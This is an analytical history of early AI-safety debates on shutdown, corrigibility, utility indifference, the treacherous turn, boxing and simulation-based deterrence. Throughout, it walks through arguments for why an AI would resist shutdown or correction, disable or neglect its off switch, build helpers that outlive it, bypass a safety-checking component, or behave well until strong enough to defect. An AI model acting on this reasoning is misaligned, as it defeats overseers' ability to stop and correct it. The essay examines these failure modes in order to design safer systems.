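On 23 May Goertzel suggested, in a passage Hibbard quoted in his reply, that the key division was between people who considered a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one. He thought a soft takeoff would allow safeguards such as regulation and careful peer review, which Hibbard was exploring, while much of what the institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he didn't find very reassuring. His later list of the institute's premises, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, included the claim that humans would have little hope of stopping a hard takeoff.

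Hibbard conceded that regulation would come too late if AI developed faster than voters and politicians could react, but he expected them to have time. He thought real machine intelligence was decades away, because a machine can't reason intelligently about horses until it has connected the word with the sight, sound and smell of them, and no research at the time was making real progress on this. He expected years or even decades more between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. Difficult technical problems would probably remain, and a superintelligence might need a long time to gain the experience that good judgement takes, as humans do. He also thought that an open society with plenty of whistle-blowers would soon hear about any secret project, and that once machines began to surprise people, frightened voters would get politicians to act.

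A shutdown works only if people can notice the danger, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the AI can stop them. Suppose inspectors need three months to recognise that an AI is dangerous, and getting a court order takes another nine. The table measures time from when the AI reaches roughly human ability, and compares a ten-year takeoff with a one-week takeoff.

| Time since human-level ability | What people are doing | Ten-year takeoff | One-week takeoff |
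| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | Puzzling over some odd results | The AI is barely above human ability | The AI is superintelligent |
| 3 months | Recognising the danger | The AI is somewhat above human ability | The AI has been superintelligent for nearly three months |
| 1 year | Using the off switch | The switch works, with nine years to spare | The AI has had 51 weeks to disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere |

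The switch and the officials are the same in both cases. Legal authority matters most in a takeoff that is neither very fast nor very slow, such as Goertzel's semi-hard takeoff, and it has to exist beforehand. If the AI needs six months, the court order comes six months too late, but an inspector who already has the authority to stop the machine can do it at three months.

Hibbard's own timetable didn't provide for anyone to have the time and authority to stop an AI. He thought regulation would be counterproductive at that stage of research, and he expected no serious political demand for it until machines showed real intelligence. Legislators would then have to write the law when time was already running out. His chips would have helped only if manufacturers had already been fitting them for years.

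An AI could also be hard to stop in a slow takeoff. The three-month figure in the example holds only if the AI doesn't hide what it wants. Ten years is also long enough for people to come to depend on the AI, and Hibbard himself thought it would be politically difficult to decide when to stop a technology that kept making people richer and saving them work.

He had a better answer to the worry that regulation would hold back careful projects and let reckless ones win. He argued that illegal projects would have to hide their computers, staff and network connections, while legal ones could draw on a federal budget of 2.3 trillion dollars. But the argument holds only where a government enforces the rules. He called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem" and hoped that democracies, being richer, would get there first.

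### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky didn't think Congress should decide even if it had the time. "There is no divine right of democracy," he wrote on 29 May, adding that Congress was dangerous because it couldn't understand how little it knew. Hibbard saw this as contempt for ordinary people, and it reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

Three years later, Hibbard (2006) was still pressing the point. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, he complained that none of the speakers at a Stanford conference seemed likely to argue for regulating intelligent machines. He also submitted *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* for the event. He asked whether the institute intended to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments had time to react and, if not, who would enforce the institute's design.

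Yudkowsky (2004) had given part of an answer two years earlier in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would act on those wishes where they agreed. He intended this to keep the programmers, or anyone else, from imposing their own values on the world.

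The plan allows for a human veto. Before launching the AI, the programmers might look at the future it predicts, or appoint a "Last Judge" to do so. The judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, can only answer yes or no and cannot ask for changes. Yudkowsky summed up the rule as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He thought that programmers who adjusted the AI until it produced a future they liked would be taking over the world. He argued that a veto would leave humanity no worse off than before.

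But if the programmers can reject one version and try another, they can use the off switch to crudely steer the outcome. Yudkowsky therefore suggested a limit of about three tries. Choosing one of three futures gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence. He warned against letting them choose among sixteen, which would give them four bits.

The judge would have a very hard job. Yudkowsky pointed out that Americans of 1800 would have found much of the America of 2000 horrifying, and that some of them would have objected to the end of slavery. A judge who rejected every shocking future would therefore block moral progress, and one who had learned to expect shocks might approve a disaster. Yudkowsky wasn't sure his theory would require a judge, and said setting one up safely would be difficult.

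This veto differs from an ordinary off switch mainly because it expires. Yudkowsky thought that at some point somebody had to make the last decision and set the AI "irrevocably in motion". Until then the programmers could shut it down, and a young AI that couldn't make sense of humanity's wishes would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. Afterwards it would stop only if it concluded that humanity's extrapolated wishes were for it to stop. The AI would give some weight to actual protests, but it could override them if it predicted that the protesters would later regret getting their way.

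An AI that misunderstood humanity could therefore also misunderstand the demand to stop. A switch that stays available doesn't depend on the AI's judgement in this way, at least while people can still reach it, and it lets them respond to what the AI has actually done. The Last Judge would see only a forecast made by the AI being judged. Yudkowsky's precaution was that nobody should launch the AI until it had proved significantly better than its programmers at checking whether such an AI works. That is sensible, but the programmers would have to rely on their own inferior checking to confirm that the AI was better.

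Yudkowsky wanted the veto to lapse for a serious reason: a permanent switch gives whoever holds it lasting power over everyone else. This is a good argument against leaving the switch with the programmers, but a weaker one against leaving it with an elected body, which is roughly what Hibbard wanted. The essay gives governments no part in the decision, since the programmers would appoint the judge. The judge's refusal also wouldn't bind other projects. Yudkowsky warned that Moore's Law kept lowering the skill needed to wipe out the species, so a refusal could leave humanity worse off if a careless rival used the delay.

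### Whether one project could outrun everyone else

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the speed of takeoff on their shared blog in late 2008, and the institute later collected the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Much of the debate concerns economic growth and evolution, but on 30 November Hanson raised the issue that matters for intervention. He could accept that a project should try to be first with a friendly AI if nobody could prevent others from trying and the takeoff was as fast as Yudkowsky thought. He found it hardest to believe that a takeoff would be so much shorter than both the lead one team usually has over another and the time others need to react. If it took longer, competitors could catch up and governments could respond. His 1996 hope that AIs would police one another also depended on a slower takeoff.

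Hanson argued from the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a huge head start in the most powerful technology of its time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson thought that good tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community. He expected the same of AI, and he expected leaks and shared standards to keep competitors fairly close together. A leading project would then need things that its competitors could withhold.

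Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools hadn't made his team much faster at inventing tools, whereas an AI could redesign the mind doing the designing. He said an AI could also grow suddenly. Hominid brains had taken about five million years to become five times larger, but an AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, perhaps by taking over badly defended computers. He doubted that AIs would share much knowledge, because two AIs with different designs would store even the concept of an apple in incompatible forms. Hanson answered that this was true of visionary research projects, but commercial software makers work much harder to match standards.

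Yudkowsky distinguished three ways the technology might develop, with different consequences for anyone hoping to intervene. If progress is smooth, no project gets far enough ahead to dominate, even if the competitors keep their work secret. If progress is steeper, one project will dominate unless they share their technology. If progress contains cliffs, even sharing fails, because a project that has agreed to share could make one more discovery that would let it take over. Agreements between projects therefore make the most difference in the steep case. Yudkowsky thought AI progress would contain cliffs, but Hanson had not yet seen a convincing argument for this.

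On 5 December Hanson wrote that if all projects agreed that the problem was very serious, they would isolate their AIs, test their values and slow development enough to keep track of it. Yudkowsky said this wouldn't work, because an AI that behaved well in tests would later face very different conditions and would have to keep exactly the right values through a billion successive changes to itself. He said that ensuring this required mathematics that nobody had.

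The book's extract from the discussion ends with Hanson asking why watching an AI develop through near-human levels would reveal *nothing* useful about its later values. He had a point, because tests that miss some dangerous AIs can still catch others, which somebody can then switch off. But a project can slow down safely only if it has time to spare, so his proposal depends on rivals slowing down as well. He thought that if Yudkowsky could convince most rivals of the danger, they would wait for a solution and help look for one.

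Yudkowsky was unusually specific about what would count against him. On 3 December he listed developments that his analysis said shouldn't happen:

- An AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then gets stuck.
- Programmers push an AI that does little to modify itself past the human level, and it goes on improving smoothly without an intelligence explosion.
- Many specialised AIs, none more capable overall than a person, trade knowledge and skills and improve rapidly as a group, though none of them could do it alone.

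He added that it would be some evidence against his view if programmers could improve an AI smoothly even as far as average human ability.

Hanson relied mostly on evidence from the past, and he wanted people to test a theory on familiar cases before applying it to a distant future. He estimated that the arrival of humans, farming and industry had each raised the growth rate by a similar factor, whereas he took Yudkowsky's theory to predict that the arrival of humans would stand out. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was overinterpreting him. He also asked how anyone using only ideas tested before humans existed could have foreseen human intelligence, and Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to foresee it.

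Hanson couldn't recall a small team ever suddenly gaining power through tools that rapidly improved one another, so such a case would presumably have counted against his view. If the case were an AI project, the evidence would arrive too late for anyone to switch the AI off. Evidence against Yudkowsky's view would mostly emerge gradually, leaving people time to act on it.

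## 2007 to 2010: why an AI would resist being switched off, and designs that would not

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether people would have time to stop an AI, but time matters much less if the AI doesn't resist. Most list members assumed it would, as Good had in his 1970 warning. When they gave a reason, it was usually malice, resentment or a survival instinct. Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2000 that these human traits came from evolution and that designers didn't have to build them into a machine.

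Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher trained as a physicist, argued that an AI would need none of these traits to resist shutdown. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) derived the resistance from the AI's goal, whatever that goal was. He posted the paper on his website on 30 November 2007, and it was published in February 2008 in a conference volume that Goertzel co-edited.

Omohundro presented the argument at the conference in Memphis in early March. Another speaker asked the audience whether they would go full speed ahead with general AI even if it was highly likely to cause human extinction. Omohundro was shocked when about half raised their hands. He told this story on 19 March at a meeting of the World Transhumanist Association, in a longer talk called *AI and the Future of Human Morality* (2008).

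### How a goal leads to self-protection

Omohundro's example is a robot that wants only to play good chess. One might expect it to behave like a gentle scholar, but he argued that it would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful:

1. The robot compares the futures its actions could lead to, and picks the action that it expects to produce the most good chess.
2. In any future where somebody has switched it off, it plays no chess.
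3. It therefore rates those futures very low and acts to prevent them.

The robot treats the off switch like any other obstacle to playing chess, such as an invitation to play basketball. It doesn't fear death or dislike its owners. It would also try to take over other computers, because more computing power means better chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, but that members of his early audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

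Self-protection of this kind is less fixed than an instinct because it depends on the robot's goal. Omohundro said that a future without the robot is a future without chess, but that holds only if nobody else plays or if the robot cares only about its own games. A robot that wanted good chess to be played, no matter who played it, might let its owners replace it with ten better robots.

He also argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would come to reason like the chess robot, however its builders had designed it. He relied on a theorem from economics that an agent can lose resources for nothing unless it acts as if it were an expected utility maximiser, which gives every outcome a value and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted total. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning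 fuel without ending up better off. Evolution and markets remove only the weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting, but an AI that can inspect its own design has a reason to remove all of them in advance.

This supports less than Omohundro needed. The theorem requires an agent's preferences to be consistent, but it doesn't limit what they are about. An AI that valued obeying its owner's latest instruction, including an instruction to stop, could be consistent. The robot's resistance to being switched off comes from the kind of goal it has in the example, an open-ended one that it can pursue only while it is running.

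An AI's utility function assigns a value to each outcome, and Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect theirs from modification. A chess-playing AI that let somebody turn it into a basketball player would play less chess for the rest of its existence. An AI would therefore resist correction for the same reason it would resist shutdown. He thought barriers would only slow it down. If its designers kept it from editing its own program, it might build an assistant with a better program and ask it for help.

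Later writers often left out his main qualification, that he was describing what happens by default. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument on his Self-Aware Systems website, defines drives as tendencies that the system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". He hoped that designers would change the default.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the search space its programmers defined. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which search only board positions. Pulling out a plug isn't a move, so extra computing power would never bring it into the search. But Omohundro's robot can consider basketball and chess books, so its options already extend well beyond the board. His argument applies once a system's model of the world includes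 its own off switch and what happens when someone uses it.

### Shulman's doubt

Omohundro originally thought it would be trivial to design a smart machine that was definitely harmless. The machine would run on one particular computer for a year, play the world chess champion at the end, and then turn itself off. It would be designed to treat leaving that computer as the worst possible outcome, and failing to turn itself off as another terrible one.

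Carl Shulman, later a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, pointed out a possible flaw. Just before the machine turns itself off, it can't be certain that it has done its job. The champion might have been an impostor, the year might not be over, or the whole match might have taken place in a simulation. If a mistaken shutdown would be bad enough, even a tiny doubt makes it worth staying on to investigate. Omohundro said this shook him. He imagined the machine using up all the resources in the universe to find out whether reality was as it seemed.

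Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine sees a one-in-a-million chance that it hasn't finished its task, that a mistaken shutdown would lose it a billion units of value, and that one more check uses up 100 units. Shutting down now carries an expected loss of 1,000 units, so the check is worth making. If each check cuts the doubt to a tenth, the expected loss soon falls below 100 and the machine switches off. It keeps investigating only if its doubts shrink very slowly or the possible loss is practically unlimited. A doubt about an impostor would probably shrink quickly, but a doubt about living in a simulation might not.

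Shulman's objection also depends on how the machine weighs two mistakes. If the odds are a million to one that it is time to switch off, the machine should overstay only if switching off too early is about a million times worse than switching off too late. Omohundro had made overstaying terrible, but he didn't say how bad a premature shutdown would be by comparison. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust designs that look obviously safe, but it doesn't show that every such design will fail.

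Omohundro considered having the machine assign no value to outcomes in any world that differs from the one its designers believe in, so that it would gain nothing by investigating such worlds. But he compared such a machine to someone in the film *The Matrix* who would rather stay in a pleasant simulation than learn the truth. It would act as if it were certain to be in the world where it could gain value, and it would avoid spending resources to find out otherwise. He found it disturbing that a system's goals might affect its beliefs.

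The machine's beliefs needn't change. It could think it quite likely that something has gone wrong and still ignore the possibility, because nothing it did in that case would count. The machine would then switch off on time, but it would be useless at noticing real mistakes. It would have no reason to tell anyone if the champion really was an impostor.

### Tyler's proposal: make being off as good as being on

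Tim Tyler thought Omohundro had given up too easily. In *Stopping Superintelligence*, Tyler argued that engineers could build a superintelligence that didn't object to being switched off. The essay is undated, but it cites the transcript of Omohundro's March 2008 talk, and Tyler linked to the essay on LessWrong in 2010.

Tyler's example is a gold-mining AI that turns the entire planet to rubble in search of gold. It strongly resists being switched off because that would slow production. He considered two familiar remedies. One was to build an AI that shares human values, but this would be a hard engineering project, and he expected less careful projects to finish first. The other was to build an AI that lets people keep updating its goals, much as Isaac Asimov's robots obey each new command, but such systems resist changes to their goals. He therefore chose the simpler task of building an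 AI that stops at a set time or on request. He argued that if its owners can stop it, they can probably reprogram and restart it, which gives them a crude way to change its goals.

He answered Shulman partly by saying that a poorly supported doubt wouldn't make a well-built agent stay on. This misses the point, because such a doubt can still be worth acting on when the possible loss is huge. His other answer is much better. The designers choose the value of being off, so they can always keep it equal to the expected value of staying on. The AI then loses nothing from a mistaken shutdown, so even a large doubt gives it no reason to stay on.

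Suppose that running is worth 100 to the mining AI and being off is worth 0. There is a 50 per cent chance that its owners will switch it off, and disabling the switch would lower its total by 1. It can expect 50 if it leaves the switch alone, but if it disables the switch it is sure to keep running and end up with 99, so it disables the switch.

Now suppose the designers raise the value of being off to 100. If the AI leaves the switch alone, it gets 100 whatever its owners decide. If it disables the switch, it gets 99, which is 1 less.

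The designers must not make the AI prefer being off, because it would then try to get itself switched off, for instance by frightening its owners. The table adds this option, again with a penalty of 1.

| Value of being off | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Provoke a shutdown | What the AI does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 99 | −1 | Disables the switch |
| 90 | 95 | 99 | 89 | Disables the switch |
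| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | Leaves the switch alone |
| 110 | 105 | 99 | 109 | Provokes a shutdown |

With these numbers, the AI leaves the switch alone if being off is worth anything between 98 and 102. If the AI lost only 0.01 by interfering, the safe range would shrink to between 99.98 and 100.02. A superintelligence might be able to interfere while losing almost nothing, so its designers would have to make the two values almost exactly equal.

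The two values would also have to stay equal. If the AI finds a new seam of gold and running becomes worth 150, while being off is still worth 100, leaving the switch alone gives it 125 and disabling the switch gives it 149, so Tyler wanted the value of being off to adjust continuously. Researchers later called the general approach utility indifference, and Stuart Armstrong worked out a formal version.

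But an AI that doesn't care whether it is switched off also doesn't care whether the switch works. Suppose the switch breaks, and repairing it would use resources worth 1 to the AI. The AI gets 100 if it ignores the fault and 99 if it fixes it, so it leaves the switch broken and has no reason to tell anyone. If the copper cable leading to the switch is worth 2 to the AI, it will rip the cable out. It would also have no reason to put a switch in any new machine it designs.

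The designers could make the AI value a working switch in itself. If a working switch were worth 5 units to the AI, the AI would give up as much as 5 units of other value to repair a broken one. But it could also keep the switch in perfect condition inside a locked vault, where nobody could use it. The designers want the AI to value people's ability to use the switch when they choose to, which is harder to define than a number for how much the AI values being off.

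Tyler treated building an AI that lets people switch it off and building one that switches itself off as closely related problems with very similar solutions. Indifference solves only the first, because an AI that values being on and being off equally will let its owners press the button but has no reason to press it itself when the year is up.

### Helpers, subcontractors and what counts as off

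Tyler acknowledged the other difficulties. One is deciding what people have to switch off, because an AI may build other machines and hire contractors. Its owners could turn it off and still face "an army of its minions and hired help" digging for gold. An ordinary maximiser might also deliberately spread its work around so that an attack on its headquarters wouldn't stop it.

Equalising the two values removes that second motive, because the AI no longer needs to survive an attack. But it would still build helpers while running, because helpers dig up more gold.

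The designers also have to define "off". If it means taking no action after a certain date, the AI may destroy itself to guarantee this. Tyler imagined it using a nuclear bomb.

The last difficulty is how far ahead the AI should look. If it cares about what happens after it stops, it has a reason to set up helpers that will carry on its work. If it doesn't care, it may put off problems until after it stops. For example, an AI that places no value on anything after 2100 would have no reason to prevent its waste from causing damage in 2101. Tyler compared this with a theory of ageing in which harmful genes survive because their effects come late in life. He noted that the dilemma arises only if the AI has some idea when it will stop, so owners might avoid the problem by shutting it down without notice.

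He proposed several remedies. Before the shutdown, the AI should spend a period doing nothing, during which its score depends on *not* taking any of the actions that used to earn it value. This would give it a reason to call off its helpers. It should count machines it has built as parts of its own body and switch them off too, and it should keep track of contractors and tell them to stop. Its designers should laboriously specify what being off means, and should regularly stop and inspect the AI instead of leaving it running for long periods.

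Tyler admitted that this would leave some risk. He also predicted that owners would have a strong reason not to switch such machines off regularly, "because of how useful they are". This is the dependence argument again, and it applies even if the AI's values have been changed to make it willing to be switched off.

### The exchange on LessWrong

In 2010 Tyler defended his proposal in the comments on LessWrong. He expected a large team at a company or government department to build the first machine intelligence, and he found it incredible that some of the smartest people on the planet would leave out the big red stop button. He asked how hard it could be to tell a machine to count to 1,000 and then stop.

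One commenter replied that an AI might escape supervision without intending to. Suppose one component checks the AI's plans for danger, which slows its planning. The AI could find a way of planning that bypasses this component simply because it is faster, and its supervisors would see only a harmless improvement. This is much like ripping out the copper cable. Tyler's change to the AI's values removes its reason to attack a safeguard, but it could still damage one while doing something else.

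Others objected that a stop button wouldn't stop any AIs that the original had created. Tyler quoted the remedies from his essay, and a critic asked how they would work. The critic wanted to know whether every piece of code the AI had written counted as a minion, and whether the AI would have to erase ideas it had planted in the minds of people it talked to. The critic also thought that an AI that expected its goals to change before a shutdown might first erase its knowledge of its helpers, so that it couldn't call them off. Tyler answered that the AI's goals wouldn't change, because it would have one utility function throughout. That function would value being gradually shut down and give a very low rating to any outcome in which the AI hadn't properly stopped.

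That is a fair reply about the change of goals, but it depends on the word "properly". Another commenter said it took him thirty seconds to think of ways to steer the future towards his goals even if he knew when he would cease to exist. He thought getting an AI to respect the spirit of a shutdown involved many of the same difficulties as making it friendly.

Tyler's central claim was that stopping is one of the simplest goals a machine can have, and far easier to specify than the whole of human values. Someone objected that a kill switch on a smarter-than-human AI is reliable only if the AI wants to be off whenever people would want it off. They said anyone who could build such a switch could also build an AI that did what people wanted in general, and wouldn't need the switch. A commenter who disagreed with both sides on other points replied that an AI could reliably understand "shut down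 now", and even translate a document into Russian, without being able to do anything sensible about world peace.

Tyler seems to have been right that stopping is the easier problem. Designers can solve it without settling what a good life is or whose values count. But it isn't as easy as counting to 1,000, because a counting program has no helpers or contractors and leaves nothing behind. The more an AI has done in the world, the more its designers have to specify which of its effects should end when it stops. Tyler also assumed that engineers could give a superintelligence whatever utility function they chose. He thought this reasonable because people regularly give chess computers simple goals, but several of his critics considered specifying the utility function the hardest part.

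People also disagreed about whether anyone would install a switch. Like Tymes in 2000, a commenter cited the internet as something nobody could easily switch off. Tyler replied that the internet's builders had never thought it dangerous, so they had no reason to add "paranoid safety features". But that means a switch depends on somebody recognising the danger before building the machine.

### Nelson's threat

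Tyler's method can work only on an AI whose builders adopt it. In August 2007, Rolf Nelson had proposed on SL4 a way to influence even a hostile AI that people had no power over. Nelson later co-wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with Yudkowsky, Shulman and others.

Nelson imagined that in 2040 the world would get either a Friendly AI or a rogue AI that wanted only to calculate some number to 400 decimal places and would turn the Earth into computing hardware to do it. Nelson suggested publicly promising in 2007 that, if the Friendly AI came first, people would later ask it to recreate the rogue in a simulation that the rogue couldn't distinguish from the real 2040. They would let the simulated rogue finish its calculation if it spared humanity, but switch it off before it finished if it tried to destroy humanity.

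A real rogue AI in 2040 would read about this promise on the internet. Since it couldn't tell whether it was real or simulated, it might decide to behave. Nelson was using Omohundro's reasoning to people's advantage, because people can threaten to switch off an AI that wants to keep running to achieve its goal.

Nelson had noticed a similar argument about a human. The philosopher Adam Elga had written about a Dr. Evil who learns that he may be a duplicate, and that the duplicate faces torture unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, though he wasn't entirely comfortable with this. Nelson (2007), in *Adam Elga on deterrence*, guessed that Elga himself would not. He acknowledged that such a threat wouldn't sway him or his readers either, but the important question was whether it might sway an AI.

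His calculation for an idealised AI shows why the threat needn't be very believable. It assumes that seizing everything is worth 1 to the AI if the world is real and 0 if it is a simulation. Sparing humanity is worth 0.999 in both cases, because a calculating machine can easily leave people some room. If the AI assigns probability *p* to being in a simulation, seizing everything has an expected value of 1 − *p*, so it does better to spare humanity whenever *p* is greater than 0.001.

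Nelson called this a possible last line of defence. He listed ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its programmers might have built in the assumption that its world was real. The AI's goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or forbid it to give in to manipulation. He thought the plan would probably fail but was worth trying, given what was at stake.

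Readers discussed the idea again on LessWrong, in *Rolf Nelson: How to deter a rogue AI by using your first-mover advantage*. One said his own answer to any such threat would be "Bring on the torture!", because only the real world mattered and any simulated copy of him would agree and willingly suffer for the cause. Another replied that this didn't apply to Nelson's rogue AI, which wants to finish a calculation. A calculation finished inside a simulation is still finished, so the simulated rogue has something real to lose.

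The same point limits the threat to AIs with goals of that kind. An AI that wants to make paperclips may not count simulated ones. It would reason that it should seize everything in case its world is real, because nothing it does in a simulation will make any difference. A defender of the idea conceded this and added that the goal must also be one the AI can fully satisfy, such as a finite calculation. He may have conceded too much, because the Friendly AI could promise to make some real paperclips outside the simulation. Several readers preferred to see the idea as a trade in which each AI does something for the other in the worlds it controls.

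Another objection was that the rogue could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world, so that threats from anyone simulating it would have no effect. Someone calculated when this would help the AI, assuming that people carry out the threat anyway. An AI that blinds itself in this way succeeds only if it isn't in a simulation, so with Nelson's numbers it gets 1 − *p*, against 0.999 for staying open to the threat. It therefore does better by blinding itself only when *p* is below 0.001, and in that case it would have ignored the threat anyway. The objection works only if people wouldn't carry out the threat against an AI that had blinded itself.

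A mathematician objected that nobody could simulate every possible rogue, since there are so many numbers one might want to calculate. The defender answered that a random sample would do, and he was right. Suppose there are a million equally likely rogues, and the Friendly AI simulates one at random. Any particular rogue is very unlikely to be simulated, but it was just as unlikely to have been built, so the two small chances cancel out. The Friendly AI would, however, need a good idea of which rogues people might have built, and enough computing power to deceive a superintelligence about the world it lived in. The mathematician doubted that the deception would work, because a very capable AI might notice small flaws. The defender thought that an AI which had never seen the real world wouldn't know how much detail to expect.

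The threat also depends on somebody having a chance of building a Friendly AI, since otherwise nobody would run the simulation. That chance can be small. If it is 1 per cent, and the Friendly AI would simulate one rogue, then a rogue that reasons as Nelson hoped should put its own chance of being simulated at about 1 per cent. That is ten times what his example requires. If the chance of a Friendly AI is only one in 10,000, it would have to promise to simulate at least eleven rogues to meet the requirement.

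## Which later research concepts came from the lists

While Tyler and Nelson were making their proposals on lists and blogs, university researchers were starting to publish on the same problems. Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, credits the Extropians list with "many important new ideas" that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others later developed in public. The timeline stops at 1993, so it doesn't identify those ideas.

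Three kinds of evidence can help to trace an idea to the lists. The best is a citation of the exchange in the later work, but academics seldom cite emails, so a missing citation means little. It is also good evidence if someone who took part in the exchange wrote the later work, although people can forget an idea and pick it up again elsewhere. An earlier appearance of the same argument on the list is very weak evidence, because people often reinvent arguments, as subscribers apparently did with Good's.

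It seems fair to say that a concept came from the lists if the later work cites them or shares an author with them. If list members got the idea from an older source that later researchers could also read, the lists only passed it on. Without a citation or shared author, the later work is independent, however early the idea appeared on the lists.

### Confinement and question-answering AI

Boxing originated outside the lists. Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines, and Vinge had attacked the proposal, before the surviving archive begins. The problem is older still in computer security, where Butler Lampson asked in 1973 how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. List members added a long argument about the gatekeeper, followed by the AI-box games.

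The subject entered academic philosophy in 2010, when David Chalmers published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". He considered running AIs inside a simulated world that leaks no information, and called the result a "leakproof" singularity. He noted that a perfect seal would be pointless because nobody outside could learn anything from what happened inside. Fabulich had made much the same point in 2000, when he compared an AI with no means of communicating to a giant space heater. Chalmers seems to have reached it independently, since there is no sign that he knew of Fabulich's message, but he did cite Yudkowsky's page about the games. A commenter under *AI Risk & Opportunity* compared Chalmers's paper to the film *The Terminator*, because both brought old ideas to a wider public.

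Two papers on the subject followed in 2012. "Thinking Inside the Box", by Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examined an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Bostrom had argued about these matters on the Extropians list in 1996, and Sandberg had done so there in 2002, in the discussion of the games. Roman Yampolskiy's "Leakproofing the Singularity" took its title from Chalmers and its definition of the problem from the kind of computer security Lampson worked on. Both papers cite the games.

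The lists passed on an existing idea of confinement, but they were partly the source of the academic worry that the human keeper is the weak point. That worry spread mainly through one web page. The surrounding emails, including Finney's doubts about how committed the gatekeepers had been, were much less visible to people who hadn't been on the lists.

### Instrumental goals and the treacherous turn

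An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with something else. In 2012 Bostrom argued that some of these goals are convergent, meaning they would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many different situations. Staying switched on is the usual example. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, credits the argument to Bostrom, Omohundro and a 2015 paper on corrigibility.

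Clemmensen had made the central point on the Extropians list in 1996, when he argued that more computing capacity would best serve many different goals. *AI Risk & Opportunity* finds the idea even earlier, in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a program that spreads from computer to computer comes to seek resources and its own survival. Omohundro derived his version from the economics of rational choice, and nothing suggests that he got it from Clemmensen. Bostrom's source is harder to determine. He took part in the 1996 discussion and had probably read Clemmensen's message, but by 2012 he could also read Omohundro's much fuller argument. The concept researchers now use seems to have developed independently of the lists, though Bostrom may have first met it there.

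One of the objections has also returned. Forste told Clemmensen that a superintelligence would have many projects and that most of them would go better with human cooperation. Thorstad makes a more careful version of this point. Even if self-preservation helps with one of an agent's goals, it doesn't necessarily help with the whole set, which might include respect for what people want. The argument also has to cover cases where the agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe, which would set back many goals. Thorstad is right to ask for the missing premise, but this is no reassurance about an agent with no goals that involve people, which was the case Clemmensen had in mind.

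Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* named the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise correct it, and pursues its own goals once they no longer can. Ryan's novel also contains the idea, in a program that fakes its own death and grows stronger in secret. On the list in 1996, Bostrom described a machine that looked perfectly decent while it steered society towards disaster, though it never openly turned on anyone. Yudkowsky added the turn in his 2003 dispute with Hibbard, where he described an AI that would please people until it expected to win a fight against them. Because Bostrom wrote both the early message and the book, the concept passes the test of shared authorship. It came from several people's posts on the lists, though novelists had used the idea before any of them.

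### Armstrong's compensating term

Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined somebody with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. Before betraying anyone, an ordinary AI would have to take control of the explosives or the person. An AI that didn't care whether the explosives went off would probably leave them alone, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail. The person could then still destroy it.

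Armstrong looked for a way to make the AI not care whether it is blown up that works when its utility function is too complicated for people to follow. The obvious method is to give being blown up the same value as a successful betrayal. Armstrong pointed out that this requires knowing exactly what betrayal is worth to the AI, and that anyone who knew this would just set the value of betrayal to zero or lower.

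His solution ties the detonator to a random event, such as a quantum measurement. If the result is 1, the explosives almost certainly go off, and if it is 0, they don't. Let *u* be the AI's original utility function, which gives a value to every possible world ω. Take all the worlds that share the same history up to the measurement, and call those with result 1 *E*₁ and those with result 0 *E*₀. *U*(*E*₁) and *U*(*E*₀) are the average values that *u* gives to the two groups, weighted by probability. The AI's new utility function *v* is the same as *u* everywhere except in *E*₁, where

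*v*(ω) = *u*(ω) − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀)

The subtraction removes what the AI expected to get if the explosives went off, and the addition gives it what it would have expected if they didn't. The average of *v* over *E*₁ then equals *U*(*E*₀). Armstrong proved that, before the measurement, the AI will make the same decisions however likely the explosion is.

Tyler had also wanted the value of being off to keep pace with the value of staying on, but he hadn't said how to calculate it. Armstrong's formula calculates the compensation from *u*, separately for each history, so it rises whenever staying on becomes more valuable. People can use the formula without understanding *u*, as long as they have access to it.

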